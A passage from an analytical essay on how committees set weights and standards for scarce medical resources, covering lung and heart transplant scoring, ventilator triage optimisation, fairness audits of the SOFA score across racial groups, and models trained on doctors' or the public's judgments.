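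In November 2025 the board voted for its emergency change to the score, raising the weight on efficiency to 15% in the hope that fewer organs would go to patients out of ranked order. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that every other weight fell in proportion. Urgency and survival after a transplant therefore keep the same weight relative to each other, but both count for less relative to efficiency, which is rated by distance. Suppose one candidate has 50 of the 90 points available for everything except distance and 3 of the 10 for distance, and another has 46 and 6. The first led by 53 to 52 under the old weights, but with the same ratings the second now leads by 52.4 to 51.7.

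The lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it feared more deaths among the most urgent patients, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. This fear has some support from the earlier simulations, in which moving from 10% to 15% led to nine more deaths. That estimate is rough, because the simulations took all five points from the two survival measures and used the old distance scales. Patient groups who commented on HRSA's proposal in July 2026 also objected that the board had skipped the usual public consultation and most of the usual modelling. The board may have had good reasons to value orderly placement more highly, but it was choosing a different trade-off rather than responding to better forecasts.

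### What the curve leaves out

The policies an optimiser discards depend on the outcomes people ask it to count. An optimiser that counts only survivors and life-years discards A and C, because A and B do better on both. Yet any w below 0.46 selects A and C, and someone who thinks the young have a special claim could defend that choice, because they would count youth as a third outcome, on which A and C do best.

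A committee that cares only about lives and life-years still has to choose between two pairs, A and B or B and D. The program can calculate that the pairs tie when one more survivor is worth 48 life-years.

A weighted score can also miss a compromise, such as giving the beds to A and D. No pair beats A and D on both survival gain and youth, but no value of w gives them the highest score. If the committee instead used a lottery that gave the beds to A and C two-thirds of the time and to A and B one-third of the time, the average survival gain would be the same as for A and D, and the average youth would be higher.

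*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) proves a similar result for organ waiting lists. In Okada's model, any set of weights on groups of patients leads to a fixed priority order, and these orders are the corners of the set of achievable outcomes. Lotteries between the orders reach the outcomes in between. He uses this result to find policies that do as much good as possible without leaving any region worse off than if it kept its own organs. A purely utilitarian policy can leave regions with many donors worse off by sending too many of their organs elsewhere. The proof assumes that all organs are of one type and that every patient is equally likely to be compatible and to leave the list. Okada accepts that real transplantation does not meet these conditions exactly. The requirement that no region should lose is a moral or political choice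 that he makes before the algorithm runs.

Some researchers think committees should stop weighting the features of patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that the lung survey treated means as ends. A person who wants fewer deaths has to guess which weight on urgency would achieve that. The researchers instead showed people pairs of outcomes for the whole heart system, such as years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplants for people from deprived areas. After about 40 choices per person, a program worked out each person's weights, and an optimiser then looked for the policy that best served the average of those weights.

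In simulations of April to December 2019, this policy gained 10.1 years of life per donor heart, compared with 4.5 under the current tiers. It also did at least slightly better on every other outcome except distance. If the simulator is accurate, most people would probably prefer it whatever their exact weights. The weights matter more when choosing between it and a simpler policy that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years. The simpler policy gained 10.2 years per heart, but only 60.8% of candidates from deprived areas got a transplant, compared with 66.2% under the optimised one.

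When people are asked about outcomes, they don't have to guess how a scoring system behaves. This works less well for principles that concern who is chosen and why, such as repaying someone who once donated a kidney, unless the researchers list such repayment as an outcome too. The 26 participants, who came from academic communities, disagreed widely. Their weights on waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Zilberstein and colleagues took the mean, which they describe as one of many possible ways to combine the answers.

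### Optimising ventilator triage

Researchers can also use optimisation to write the rules that staff follow. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues wanted rules that were simple enough to use under stress and open to public debate. They used records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at three hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020. New York's official guideline ranks patients by their SOFA scores when they first need a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours. The researchers kept these three decision points and used a program to search for better decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions.

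The program looked for the trees with the lowest expected penalty. The researchers set the basic penalty at 100 for a death and 1 for a survival, and raised penalties by 10% for each further period on a ventilator. They then replayed the patients' arrivals with fewer ventilators than the hospitals had. The new rules reduced the extra deaths caused by the shortage by up to 25%, compared with both the state guideline and first come, first served. Fewer patients were refused ventilators under the new rules than under the guideline.

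The 25% is the best result across the simulated shortages, and it depends on an assumed death rate for patients taken off a ventilator early to help someone else. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so their records included no such patients. The researchers had to choose a rate, and the doctors on the team thought 90% or 95% was realistic.

Changing the values assigned to outcomes made little difference as long as a death remained far worse than a survival. This is reassuring but expected, since the program has essentially one aim. The exact weights matter more when an optimiser has to balance aims that favour different patients.

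Grand-Clément and colleagues built one version that used only SOFA scores, one that added age, and one that added other illnesses. They knew that including other illnesses might harm people from poorer communities, but they wanted to estimate how many lives the extra information could save. Such estimates are useful in a moral argument because a committee that excludes age from its rule can see how many more lives including it might save. Later work gave optimisers more aims to balance. Li and colleagues, for example, added racial equity.

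Frej, Roselli and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds*, make the moral input easier to see by entering the value of survival, the V in the earlier formula for the value of a bed, as a separate number. They make it the same for every patient. Doctors rate each patient's chances with and without a bed on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and the program looks for the allocation that saves the most lives.

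### A weight that changes with scarcity

Hospitals often put the sickest patients first in normal times and try to save the most lives in a crisis. Staff at a New Orleans hospital cut off by Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, evacuated patients who could walk first and the critically ill last. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, derive a rule that makes this shift automatically.

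The rule mixes two ways of judging an outcome. A utilitarian looks at the patients' average chance of survival. A Rawlsian, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the chance of whoever is worst off. The rule combines them with a weight r:

welfare = (1 − r) × average chance + r × lowest chance

In the simplest version, r is equal to welfare itself, so the worst off count for more when people are doing well overall. Welfare then appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives:

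welfare = average chance ÷ (1 + average chance − lowest chance)

Suppose there are 100 patients. Fifteen are frail, and a ventilator raises their chance of survival from 10% to 20%. The other 85 are stronger, and a ventilator raises theirs from 50% to 100%. If the hospital has 20 ventilators and gives them all to stronger patients, 54 people survive on average and the lowest chance of survival for any patient is 10%. If it treats the frail first, 48 survive on average and the lowest chance is 20%. Welfare is 0.375 either way, so the rule ranks the two options equally. The rule favors treating the frail first when there are more ventilators and the stronger patients first when there are fewer.

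Echenique and colleagues prove that rules of this general kind follow from a short list of premises. Most are fairly technical, such as that an outcome better for everyone is better overall. The shift comes from a premise called increasing inequality aversion, which requires that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must still be better when everyone's welfare in both outcomes shrinks in the same proportion. The argument for this premise is that inequality is acceptable when survival depends on it, but not in times of plenty.

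The paper also considers the reverse premise, that the preference must still hold when everyone's welfare grows in proportion. With some changes to the technical premises, this leads to the opposite rule, which gives the worst off more priority in a crisis. Governments sometimes act this way. A 2021 American pandemic aid law, for example, stopped states from cutting spending at high-poverty schools faster than elsewhere. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases, so a committee has to decide on moral grounds which premise fits intensive care.

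A committee that accepts the first premise still has to choose how fast r should rise. If r equals the square of welfare, the premises still hold, but the hospital in the example would put the strong first until it had about 86 ventilators instead of 20. Between those numbers, the two versions imply different choices about who should live, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either.

With fewer than 15 ventilators, treating the strong first always scores higher, however fast r rises, because the hospital cannot treat all the frail patients and the lowest chance of survival stays at 10% whatever it does. But this result depends on measuring concern for the worst off by the single lowest chance. Fourteen frail patients could each double their chance of survival without changing this measure, so someone who wants to help the frail might reasonably reject it.

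The paper also identifies a flaw in simpler rules for switching. Suppose a frail patient and a strong patient both need the only ventilator, and the hospital counts welfare below 0.4 as a crisis. If it applies the utilitarian rule for a crisis, it treats the strong patient, and average survival is 0.55, which is too high for a crisis. If it applies the Rawlsian rule for normal times, it treats the frail patient, and the lowest chance of survival is 0.20, which counts as a crisis. Whichever rule the hospital applies, the result is a situation that requires the other rule. The hospital could avoid this problem by declaring a crisis whenever it runs out of beds, but someone would then have to justify that trigger.

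Once someone has chosen r, the premises amount to a standard, because they determine who comes first at any level of supply. A committee may find it easier to judge whether inequality matters more in good times or bad than to pick a weight directly. It can then use the proof to see what its answer implies.

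## Checking which groups lose

A tool can apply the committee's weights exactly and still deny beds to one group of patients far more often than to another. The committee can check for this by running the tool on past records and comparing the results by race, sex, disability or income. But it first has to decide what should be equal, because the possible aims can conflict. It might want each group to get the same share of beds, forecasts to be equally reliable in every group, or patients whom a bed would save to have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

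### Calibration and equal error rates

A forecast is calibrated if, among patients given a 70% chance of survival, about 70% survive. An auditor checks this separately in each group because the same forecast could correspond to different survival rates for Black and White patients.

Equal error rates are a different requirement. A rule for giving out beds meets it if, in every group, the rule wrongly refuses the same share of patients who would have survived with a bed, and wrongly gives beds to the same share of patients who would die even with one.

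Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and nobody survives without a bed. The hospital gives a bed to everyone whose forecast chance of surviving with one is above 50%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an 80% forecast, who get beds | 50 | 20 |
| Patients with a 40% forecast, who do not | 50 | 80 |
| Patients who would survive if treated | 60 | 48 |
| Of these, how many the rule refuses | 20 (33%) | 32 (67%) |
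| Patients who would die even if treated | 40 | 52 |
| Of these, how many get beds | 10 (25%) | 4 (8%) |

The forecasts are calibrated in both groups. But among patients whom a bed would save, those in group 2 are twice as likely to go without one, because more of group 2 falls below the cut-off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. They compared the groups' average forecasts. In the example, patients who would survive have an average forecast of 67% in group 1 and 53% in group 2, and for patients who would die the averages are 50% and 43%. Calibrated forecasts can make both pairs of averages equal only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, here the share of patients who would survive if treated.

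A little algebra shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average forecast for patients who would survive, and b the average for those who would die. If the forecasts are calibrated, their average over the whole group is p:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

This can be rearranged as:

b ÷ (1 − a) = p ÷ (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case a is 1 and b is 0, so the left side becomes zero divided by zero.

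In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions while studying COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to be labelled high-risk. The score's defenders replied that it was calibrated. Both findings were correct, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

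Returning the decision to doctors would not avoid the conflict, because the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to human forecasts. The researchers do not recommend either measure over the other. A committee can work out how many lives would be lost by treating the groups more equally. The hospital in the example has 70 beds, and its rule saves 56 people. If it instead gave 35 beds to each group, starting with the patients who have the highest forecasts, it would refuse 53% of the patients it could have saved in group 1 and 54% in group 2. But it would save only 50 people, because 15 beds would move from patients with an 80% chance to patients with a 40% chance. Anyone who wants to save the most lives would reject this split, but it might be acceptable to someone who wants both groups to bear the shortage equally.

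### The SOFA score and Black patients

Auditors test triage scores on records from times when hospitals had enough beds, so they can see what happened to patients whom a crisis plan would have refused. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) used records of 111,885 hospital stays by 95,549 Black and White patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. It applied three crisis plans that rank patients by SOFA score to these records.

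Under a plan from Pennsylvania, patients with a SOFA score below 6 have top priority. That included 66.9% of Black patients' stays and 68.0% of White patients' stays, so comparing these shares would have revealed almost no disparity. But in that tier, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, Black patients' odds of death were 35% lower. SOFA therefore overstated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

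Miller and colleagues found that raising the cut-off by two points for Black patients roughly equalised the odds of death among those with top priority. This change would give higher priority to 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of all Black patients' stays, which they count as inappropriately deprioritised in a severe shortage.

That count depends on what the auditor wants to equalise. The study's figures imply that 9.4% of the Black patients who would move up died. Among White patients with the same scores (6 or 7), 11.1% died. The higher cut-off makes average death rates in the top tier similar for Black and White patients, but it also puts these Black patients ahead of White patients whose risk was only slightly greater. A hospital that wanted to treat patients with the same risk alike would probably make a smaller correction.

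Part of the problem may be creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to rate kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Ashana and colleagues studied 113,158 patients at 27 hospitals and found that SOFA wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top tier, and that leaving out creatinine reduced the miscalibration (cited in Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya, 2022, *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance*).

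SOFA also leaves out age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* found that each decade of age raises the risk of death as much as an extra 2.6 SOFA points do. Black patients in Miller and colleagues' data were on average 7.7 years younger than White patients, a difference worth about two points at that rate. Age may therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it, because some remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. A committee that leaves out age to protect older patients may put Black patients at a disadvantage. Adding age to SOFA improved calibration for White, Black and Hispanic patients, although disparities remained.

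Other intensive care scores have similar faults. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted death in every ethnic group, most noticeably among African American and Hispanic patients. That audit covered 166,751 patients, according to *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026), which warns against using such scores to allocate resources across racial groups. The audit found no systematic pattern in how well the scores ranked patients within each group, so a committee that checks only how well a model tells survivors from non-survivors would miss the overprediction.

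Evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, among 2,320 patients in the Yale health system, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have SOFA scores of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients in one academic health system, but no significant difference in deaths.

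A 2024 simulation, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, reached a different result. When only half the ventilators needed were available, every rule except a lottery gave ventilators to a larger share of Black and Hispanic patients than of White patients. The gap was largest when age decided priority, with 59.8% of Black patients and 46.6% of White patients getting a ventilator. These figures are compatible with the finding that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk, because a group can receive ventilators at a higher rate and still receive fewer than it should under the standard the hospital has adopted.

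### The New Jersey dispute

Schmidt and colleagues had earlier criticised New Jersey's legally binding directive of April 2020, which included a version of White and Lo's scoring policy. They argued that its points for SOFA and life expectancy compounded the disadvantages many Black patients already faced.

In *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources*, White and Lo (2021) replied that the critics had described only two of the policy's four criteria. They said the other two, which gave priority to frontline essential workers and to younger patients, would probably reduce racial disparities. Schmidt and colleagues answered that the directive assigned no points to either criterion. It mentioned them only in a later paragraph, as "other scoring considerations".

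The critics reproduced the text and seem to be right about it. Whether the extra criteria would have offset the harm is a factual question, which the ventilator simulations by Li and colleagues partly test. One of the rules they simulated resembles New Jersey's in that it combines SOFA with severe chronic illness and uses age to break ties.

| Rule, with about half the ventilators needed | Black patients who got one | White patients who got one |
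|---|---|---|
| SOFA alone | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| SOFA and chronic illness, with age as a tie-breaker | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Youngest first | 81.7% | 72.9% |

Priority for the young can therefore reverse the gap, but it hardly changed anything when used as a tie-breaker. The simulation did not cover essential workers. Schmidt and colleagues add that prioritizing the young or essential workers does not help Black patients who are neither.

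White and Lo had published a revised policy in December 2020 that gave life expectancy less influence and extra priority to people from deprived areas. New Jersey's directive still lacked these changes when Schmidt and colleagues wrote their response.

Giving extra priority to patients from deprived areas needs a different justification from correcting SOFA. If a score overestimates a group's risk, correcting it serves the hospital's existing aim of ranking patients by their chance of survival. The extra priority adds a new aim. Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022), in *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, examine whether the arguments for race-based priority in education and employment also apply to ventilators and vaccines, and suggest that the answer may be different for ventilators than for vaccines.

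### When the forecast is accurate

Better forecasts would not remove every gap. In spring 2020, six hospitals in the Boston area scored their intensive care patients in case ventilators ran out. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) analysed the scores of 498 patients in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. The lowest priority group included 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of all other patients, even though the score predicted death about equally well across racial groups. Black patients had COVID-19 more often and were sicker when they arrived.

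Only 12 Black patients were in the lowest group, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Still, the study shows how even an accurate score could carry the effects of earlier disadvantage into triage. A lottery would not have solved the problem. In a simulated shortage of 140 ventilators among 244 patients, a lottery did not consistently benefit any racial group, and it led to 88 extra deaths, compared with 76 under the score.

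Disability raises the same difficulty, because some disabilities don't affect whether a ventilator will save someone. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* reports that Alabama abandoned a policy that limited ventilators for people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury. Survival records could show whether some of these patients would have survived as often as anyone else. If so, excluding them was a mistake even for a state that only wanted to save lives.

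Other disabilities do lower a patient's chances. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator and will die without it. One has weak breathing muscles because of a disability and a 50% chance of survival if treated, and the other has a 60% chance. Over 100 such cases, a hospital that ranks patients by prognosis saves 60 people on average and never treats the disabled patient. If it tosses a coin, it saves 55 and treats the disabled patient half the time. The forecasts would pass a calibration audit, but someone could still think it unfair that a disability removes any chance of treatment, and accept five more deaths to avoid this. If the disabled patient's chance were only 10%, the coin toss would lead to 25 more deaths, and fewer people would accept it.

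White, Lo and Peek argue in *Is considering social determinants of health ethically permissible for fair allocation* that ranking patients by prognosis alone seems equitable but would worsen existing disparities. Massachusetts tried to address such concerns by changing what doctors assessed. Its first plan, in April 2020, gave lower priority to patients with serious chronic illnesses. Advocates objected that these illnesses are more common among minorities and people with disabilities, and less than two weeks later the state switched to doctors' estimates of life expectancy. In the Boston hospitals, 8% of patients received the worst rating under the first method and 16% under the second. The comparison is rough because the two methods covered different patients, but it gives little reason to think the new one was more lenient.

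### Making racial equity an explicit goal

Li and colleagues built equity into their ventilator optimiser by penalising racial imbalance, whereas auditors usually look for unequal results after a tool has been built. The optimiser uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The researchers also trained a version without the penalty to see what difference it made. The table shows results when about half the ventilators needed were available, with survival given as a percentage of survival with no shortage.

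| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Black patients who got a ventilator | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| White patients who got a ventilator | 84.5% | 82.8% |
| Lowest group's rate as a share of the highest group's | 86.9% | 95.2% |

The penalty nearly closed the gap without reducing survival. Survival even rose slightly, probably because of imperfect training or chance, since a perfect optimiser could not save more lives by taking on a second goal. The researchers also tried penalties of other sizes. Up to a point, a larger penalty made allocation more equal without lowering survival, and beyond that point survival fell. They chose the penalty at that point, but a committee that cared more about equality could reasonably have chosen a larger one.

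In the data, 23.6% of Black patients died, compared with 24.9% of White patients, so worse survival does not explain the original gap. Black patients spent longer on ventilators, 5.9 days on average against 4.3, so the optimiser could allocate ventilators to more people by passing them over. Longer ventilator use cannot be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients stayed on ventilators even longer, yet 81.7% of them got one.

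Li and colleagues had to choose a definition of equity, and they chose equal allocation rates, meaning that the same share of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients should get ventilators. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the refused patients would have survived. Few lives were lost by equalizing rates here, partly because death rates were similar for Black and White patients, who made up most of the data. Equal allocation rates lead to six more deaths in the example with two groups of 100 patients, where survival rates differ. The penalty also left out about 7% of patients, who belonged to none of the four groups, and it did not cover sex, income or disability.

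The rules on withdrawing treatment also affected equity. When the researchers let hospitals reassign ventilators every day, survival rose and the racial gaps shrank under every allocation rule they tested, including SOFA.

### Auditing decisions by staff

A committee can also audit how staff treat patients and compare a tool's results with theirs. Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026), in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, analysed 413,893 emergency visits to one Boston hospital. Staff there sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency, which is a different task from allocating intensive care beds. Within each level, the researchers compared the length of the visit, repeated steps, departures from the usual process and where patients went afterwards.

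Differences by race and gender were mostly negligible or small, while those by insurance and language were often larger. The researchers measured how strongly each characteristic was associated with where patients went next, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). At the three most urgent levels, the association was between 0.05 and 0.07 for race, 0.33 and 0.37 for insurance, and 0.42 and 0.49 for language.

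Andreswari and colleagues warn that these differences do not prove unfair treatment, because the records did not list patients' other illnesses. Record-keeping may also explain part of the differences. The researchers used hospital admission records and kept "unknown" as a category for insurance and language. If these details were missing more often for patients who went home, insurance and language would appear to influence who went home even if staff ignored both.

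Comparing patients within the same urgency level also limits what the audit can find. If nurses gave patients who spoke little English a lower level than their condition required, the audit would compare them with people who were less ill and might find no difference in treatment.

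## Taking the standard from human judgments or from a language model

Audits like the Boston one look for bias in how staff set priorities. Some researchers also use human judgments as guidance. They ask people to choose between patients, fit a model that predicts the choices, and propose using the model to guide allocation. A committee could also directly ask a language model, trained on a vast amount of human writing, who should get priority. Both approaches seem to spare the committee from choosing a principle and a weight.

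### Learning a standard for kidneys

The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg propose a method for choosing who gets a kidney transplant in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They describe a surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. after a kidney donor died in a car crash. The surgeon was groggy, had only minutes to choose a recipient and no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. They want a program that predicts what the surgeon, or the public, would say in better conditions.

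They reject two simpler designs. Developers could program moral principles directly, but people disagree about which ones to use, and the principles conflict. Developers could instead train a network on people's verdicts without specifying which features matter. That would take an enormous amount of data, and the network could not show why people put one patient ahead of another. The proposed method combines the two designs in five steps.

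1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They clarify the answers, remove duplicates, add features that ethicists have suggested, and check the result with new participants. This produces separate lists of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features.
3. They describe pairs of patients in which the features conflict, and ask participants who should get the kidney. Participants can also choose to toss a coin.
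4. A program fits a model to each person's choices and tests it on choices it has not seen.
5. The researchers correct the model so that it predicts what the person would choose without ignorance, confusion or bias.

In early surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not matter. Almost all said that urgency, waiting time, the chance of success, age and life expectancy should matter. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

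The third step uses choices between pairs of patients because people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. The American lung committee had the same difficulty when one member found the trade-offs implied by the members' answers unsettling. Choices between pairs can also reveal that features interact. Many people would favour a patient with five children, for example, but not if that patient had been convicted of child abuse. If someone chooses to toss a coin instead, that shows which differences they consider too small to matter.

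The last and most ambitious step borrows an idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can test such a claim by giving participants different amounts of information. If, for example, 60% of people would give an organ to a non-drinker ahead of a heavy drinker, but only 45% would do so after reading how addiction limits people's control over their drinking, the corrected model would predict 45%.

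To detect confusion, researchers could ask some participants to choose between patients who differ in three features, and others to choose between patients who differ in nine. If a feature counts heavily only when patients differ in nine, confusion may be the reason, though the extra features may also have given people a good reason to judge differently. To reduce bias, researchers would hide features such as race. Because a postcode can reveal race, they would also compare the model's predictions for Black and White patients who are otherwise alike. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections when they proposed them.

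They do not want the program to replace the surgeon. If it agreed with the surgeon's choice, the surgeon could be more confident, and if it disagreed, the surgeon would have a reason to think again or call the ethics committee.

### A model of intensive care doctors' choices

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built a similar model for a different decision, whether to continue life support for someone already in intensive care. Doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals first agreed on 12 criteria. The researchers then invited 75 doctors to judge 25 hypothetical patients each, and 36 completed the task. For each patient, the doctors could choose to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

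The model gives each criterion a number, and the sum of these numbers determines how likely a doctor is to choose each option. Patients' ages ranged from 40 to 85 in 15-year steps, and each step up divided the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by about 6.4. If doctors were evenly split between these two options for a 55-year-old, about 14% of those choosing between them would continue for an otherwise identical 70-year-old.

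| Change in the patient | Odds of continuing rather than withdrawing, divided by |
|---|---|
| 15 years older | 6.4 |
| One step worse expected lung function, on a three-step scale | 3.8 |
| Severe suffering instead of limited | 3.1 |
| One step frailer, on a three-step scale | 2.9 |
| One step worse expected heart function, on a four-step scale | 2.3 |
| Months more in intensive care instead of weeks | 1.1 (not statistically significant) |

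These figures imply that fifteen years of age counted about as much as 1.7 steps of frailty, a trade-off that none of the doctors had to state. A committee could read the table and object to it, which is an advantage over asking doctors to rely on intuition.

However, Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot show why the doctors considered a criterion relevant. Some doctors may have given age so much weight because they used it to estimate who would recover, and others because they thought older patients had already had a fair share of life. The difference matters because better forecasts could replace age as a guide to recovery but could not show whether it is fair to give younger patients priority.

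The model would also be a poor guide to triage. The doctors were judging whether treatment was still worthwhile for one patient, and they gave almost no weight to how much longer that patient would need the bed. In a shortage, a stay of several months could deprive several other people of their chance of treatment. Some of the same researchers had earlier applied the technique to admitting COVID-19 patients to intensive care, a decision closer to triage.

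A doctor who enters a patient's details sees what percentage of colleagues would make each choice. In one example, 9% would continue life support. The researchers chose this display partly because a direct recommendation could put more pressure on doctors to follow the majority. Some pressure probably remains, since a doctor who wants to continue life support may hesitate after seeing that 91% of colleagues would not. Four of the authors own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

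### What members of the public choose

Surveys show strong agreement on some questions. When Savulescu and his colleagues asked 109 members of the public whether to save one life or five, 107 chose the five and two chose to toss a coin, as Taurek would. Across several surveys, people also preferred patients who were more likely to survive, would live longer afterwards, were younger, or would need treatment for less time. They were willing to withdraw a ventilator from someone with a poor prognosis to save someone with a better one, which doctors rarely do.

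Significantly more people chose a coin toss when patients were nearly equal, such as when one had a 49% chance of survival and the other 51%. Even then, a substantial minority often favoured the patient with the slightly better chance. Most people therefore seem to treat a lottery much as Emanuel and colleagues do, as a way to break ties.

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, asked 172 people in Britain about the method of allocation as well as the criteria. They found that 69.2% thought it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, and 84.3% thought it acceptable to use AI in medicine in general. Only 10.5% said its use in allocation would make them less likely to donate their organs. Most expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans, but 73.3% thought it less likely to take account of the details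 of individual cases, and 61.6% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. The survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so opinions may have changed.

Participants were split on whether the AI should learn from past decisions or follow objectives that people had programmed. Learning from past decisions avoids the difficult job of setting weights, but Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that it could repeat and amplify past biases. Training on several committees' decisions might dilute any one committee's prejudices. Training on past decisions would not help a transplant service that wanted to change its priorities, for example by giving certain groups better access, because those decisions would not reflect the new policy.

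In a follow-up article, *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked 172 British adults which forecasts about a patient's behaviour should affect who gets a liver. Most would favour patients who were more likely to take their medication (78.6%) or likely to drink less (76.5%). Far fewer would favour patients who were less likely to commit crimes (24.7%) or more likely to contribute to society (21.2%). Most people seem to distinguish between behaviour that affects whether the transplant works and behaviour that reflects how useful or law-abiding the recipient will be.

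### Harris's objection

Harris thinks such preferences should not decide who lives. He was criticizing the Moral Machine experiment, an online platform that collected some 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare. Savulescu quotes him as calling the work "useless" and finding it "outrageous in the extreme" that mere preferences might determine who is condemned to death. Harris argues that a solution to a moral dilemma has to weigh the considerations on each side and give persuasive reasons for choosing one outcome over another, and that counting preferences does neither.

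The survey results lend his objection some support. People preferred to save younger patients and those with better prospects, but they also preferred to save patients without disabilities over patients with them. A model that predicted these choices perfectly would turn that preference into a rule, and its accuracy would not justify the rule.

Savulescu agrees that a policy needs reasons but thinks public preferences should still play a part, because philosophers have not agreed on a theory and a liberal democracy needs policies it can put into practice. His method, collective reflective equilibrium, starts with public judgments about particular cases, gathered through surveys, interviews or citizens' juries. People then compare these judgments with a range of moral theories and revise the theories or the judgments until they fit.

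The method could correct the preference against disabled patients. Savulescu notes that people who are blind, deaf or paralysed report being as happy as others once they have adapted, which he considers a strong argument for treating them equally. But he thinks nobody could reasonably give a permanently unconscious patient an equal claim to an organ. Many disabilities fall between these cases, and for those the method depends on the judgment of whoever applies it.

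He supports saving the greater number by pointing out that utilitarians, contractualists and the public all favour it. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because his version of contractualism favours the rule for almost the same reason as a utilitarian who counts lives. In his version, people choose a rule in their own interest without knowing which patient they will be. If everyone has the same chance of being each patient, the rule that gives a person the best chance of survival is the one that saves the most people. Rawls, who inspired this kind of contractualism, thought that people in such a position would pay special attention to whoever ends up worst off, which could lead them to a different rule.

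The earlier pair of patients, aged 35 and 50, would each gain 20 years. Their case is a harder test because the theories no longer agree. The public strongly favoured the younger patient. Savulescu's suggestion that the younger one deserves more is plausible, but he seems to have looked for a reason after seeing what the public preferred. Someone who shares Harris's views could equally well keep the fair innings rule and conclude that the public is wrong. Savulescu recognises that his argument is not decisive.

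Surveys can matter even if they are poor evidence of what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that people who pay for public hospitals have some right to see their values represented, and the liver researchers note that an unpopular policy could reduce organ donation. These are reasons to consult people before adopting a standard, and they would apply even if Taurek were right about the one and the five.

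### What the researchers still have to choose

Someone has to decide whose judgments to use. Thoral and colleagues found that frailty influenced trainee specialists significantly more than fully qualified ones, and they cite similar experiments in which the general public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw life support. Savulescu reports that people in East Asian societies show no preference for saving the young, so a model trained on British adults' judgments might give a 20-year-old priority where one trained on East Asian adults' judgments would not.

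The choice of features also affects the result. Participants in the kidney surveys disagreed about whether criminal records should count, while most of those in the first liver survey said they should not. If researchers include a person's criminal record in the descriptions, some participants will use it, and the model will learn a weight for it. Otherwise, the weight will be zero. Asking people first which features matter is a sensible safeguard, but researchers still have to decide what to do with the controversial ones.

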